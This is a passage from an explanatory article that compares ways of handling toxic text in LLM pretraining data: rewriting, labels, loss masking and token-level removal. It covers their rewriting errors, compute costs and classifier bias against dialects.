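This is promising, but it doesn't test pretraining on a rewritten corpus. A few hundred polite texts at the end of training may teach a model to be polite without removing anything it learned earlier. Detoxify both helped to choose the rewritten texts and scored the finished models, so any toxicity it misses would make the results look better than they are. The elaborate second step also matters less than the GPT2-XL results suggest, since on Falcon-7B, text from the instruction alone reduced the toxic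 share to 18%, compared with 13% for the full method.

The original and rewritten texts had an average similarity of about 0.87 in a version of the method that chose among three candidates, but that average can hide serious errors. One published example turns a profane complaint that foreigners are infuriating into "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", reversing its meaning. In another, a threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly". A third replaces a slur for Jewish people but keeps the conspiracy theory that "the Jews have taken control". The claim itself is contemptuous, as may have been the case in the BabyLM experiment, and polite wording may only make the contempt harder for a later filter to find.

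Rewriting works well for the rude answer about the lamp, whose value lies entirely in the diagnosis. It works much less well for an argument that depends on its tone. Suppose someone posts a plan for rewiring a house and gets the reply, "Brilliant. The fire brigade could use the practice." A program that takes this literally could turn a warning into praise. Even an accurate version, such as "This may be unsafe", loses the writer's certainty that the plan is dangerous. Shao and colleagues say their method can weaken several things, including sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric, and they have not yet had people systematically judge how much is lost.

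The same would happen to much of the counterspeech in political threads. The commenter who asked whether a guest should stay silent about his host's crime chose a shocking crime because a mild one would not have made the point.

### Removing tokens instead of pages

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested deletion at the level of individual tokens. They wanted to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. A classifier labeled each token of FineWeb-Edu as medical or not, and they then treated the medical tokens in one of two ways.

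In loss masking, the model still receives the marked tokens as context but gets no training in predicting them. Ordinary training minimises the sum of −log *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the right one. Masking multiplies each term by a number *m*:

loss = −the sum of *m*ⱼ × log *p*ⱼ over all tokens *j*

Here *m* is 0 for marked tokens and 1 for the rest. If "inserted the catheter" were marked in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home", the model would not learn to predict those words, but it would still use them to predict "and went home". The alternative, token removal, also replaces the marked words with a placeholder, so the model never receives them.

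Deleting whole documents wastes much more good text than filtering individual tokens. The researchers' document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Deleting documents also misses a lot of medical text, because medical phrases appear in many pages about other things. When both methods impaired the prediction of medical papers equally in models with 521 million parameters, token filtering impaired the prediction of biology papers less.

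The advantage of token removal over document filtering was largest in the biggest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters. After token removal, a model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering. The token-filtered models did little better than guessing on two medical exams. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, and the researchers detected no loss in other subjects.

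### Why hostility may behave differently

Medical knowledge, like the dangerous knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, is probably easier to filter out than rudeness, because rudeness can be expressed in common words. This is a particular problem for a filter that works on single tokens. It can mask "moron", but no token in "Did you even read the manual?" is hostile by itself. A token classifier that uses context might mark the whole question, but it would have to judge tone, which people often disagree about.

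Rathi and Radford also trained their models to refuse medical questions. The models that had undergone token removal learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing about twice as many medical questions without refusing many ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse medical questions just by telling unfamiliar text from familiar text, which is easy. To recognise toxicity, it would have to learn how people are using "toxic" words, because the words themselves are familiar from other contexts.

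The token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. Telling an insult from a quotation of that insult may require a similarly fine distinction within the filtered material.

Loss masking could still suit forums well. If a developer masked only the insult in a thread, the model would not be trained to write the insult but would still use it as context while learning to predict the objection that follows. The closest evidence comes from *IF-GUIDE*, which also worked on selected tokens but did not examine replies to insults.

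### The lamp thread and the cost

The table shows what each method does to two posts from the lamp thread, assuming the classifier makes no mistakes. The last column estimates the extra computation as a share of the computation needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text.

| Method | Post 2: "Because you put the switch on the neutral, you moron…" | Post 3: a slur, quoted to condemn it | Extra computation |
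|---|---|---|---|
| One label per 2,000 tokens | Stays, with the same label as the FAQ | Stays, with the same label as the FAQ | About 3% |
| One label per sentence | Stays, with a bad label on the first sentence only | Stays, with a bad label on the sentence with the slur | About 5% |
| Rewriting | Keeps the diagnosis, loses the insult | May lose the word that the writer objects to | About 13% |
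| Loss masking | Stays as context, but the model does not learn to write the insult | Stays as context, but the model does not learn to write the slur | 1–2% |
| Token removal | Has a placeholder for the insult | Has a placeholder for the slur | 1–2% |

The estimates rest on the common rule of thumb that running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token and training it takes about six. By this rule, a classifier of 124 million parameters, the size Korbak and colleagues used, adds 0.6% to the computation needed for training. Rathi and Radford's larger classifier adds 1% or 2%. The labels also take up space. INST reserves 48 of every 2,048 tokens for them, and a token before every sentence makes the text about 4% longer if sentences average 25 tokens.

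Rewriting takes the most compute because a model has to generate new text rather than only score existing text. If 4.1% of a three-trillion-token corpus needed rewriting, as Prabhumoye and colleagues' scores would suggest, HSPD would generate 18 versions of 124 billion tokens, or 2.2 trillion tokens. Generating a single version from the instruction alone would reduce the compute to about 1%, including the classifier. A large developer would have enough compute for any of these methods, although generation tends to be slower than the number of operations implies because a model produces tokens one after another.

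### When the classifier is wrong

All of these methods rely on a classifier and inherit its biases, but labels can preserve a model's knowledge of a group that deletion would remove, while still making the group's language rarer in what the model writes. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags half of the harmless posts in African American English and 5% of other harmless posts. Deletion would remove half of what those writers contributed. With labels, the model would still train on all of it and might predict the dialect well. But if the dialect made up 10% of the harmless posts, it would make up only 5.5% of those with the good label, so a model that always writes after that label would use the dialect about half as often.

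Loss masking would have a similar effect. The model would receive the dialect as context but be trained less to produce it. Token removal would leave gaps in harmless posts, and replies to them might no longer make sense.

Failing to catch hostile text is also a problem. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could make up for a poor classifier by marking far more tokens and training a larger model, which learned enough about other subjects from what remained. Doing this for toxicity would be risky, because the harmless text just below the threshold is likely to include a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities. More encouragingly for forums, where people usually label whole comments, they found that classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents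 were only slightly worse at marking single tokens.

When a filter wrongly flags a harmless post, rewriting changes what the post says. A program might turn dialect into standard English, or a joke between friends into a formal request. Deletion leaves a gap and labeling keeps the original words, but a rewritten post looks like any other, so a later auditor cannot tell that its author never wrote it unless the developer has kept the original.
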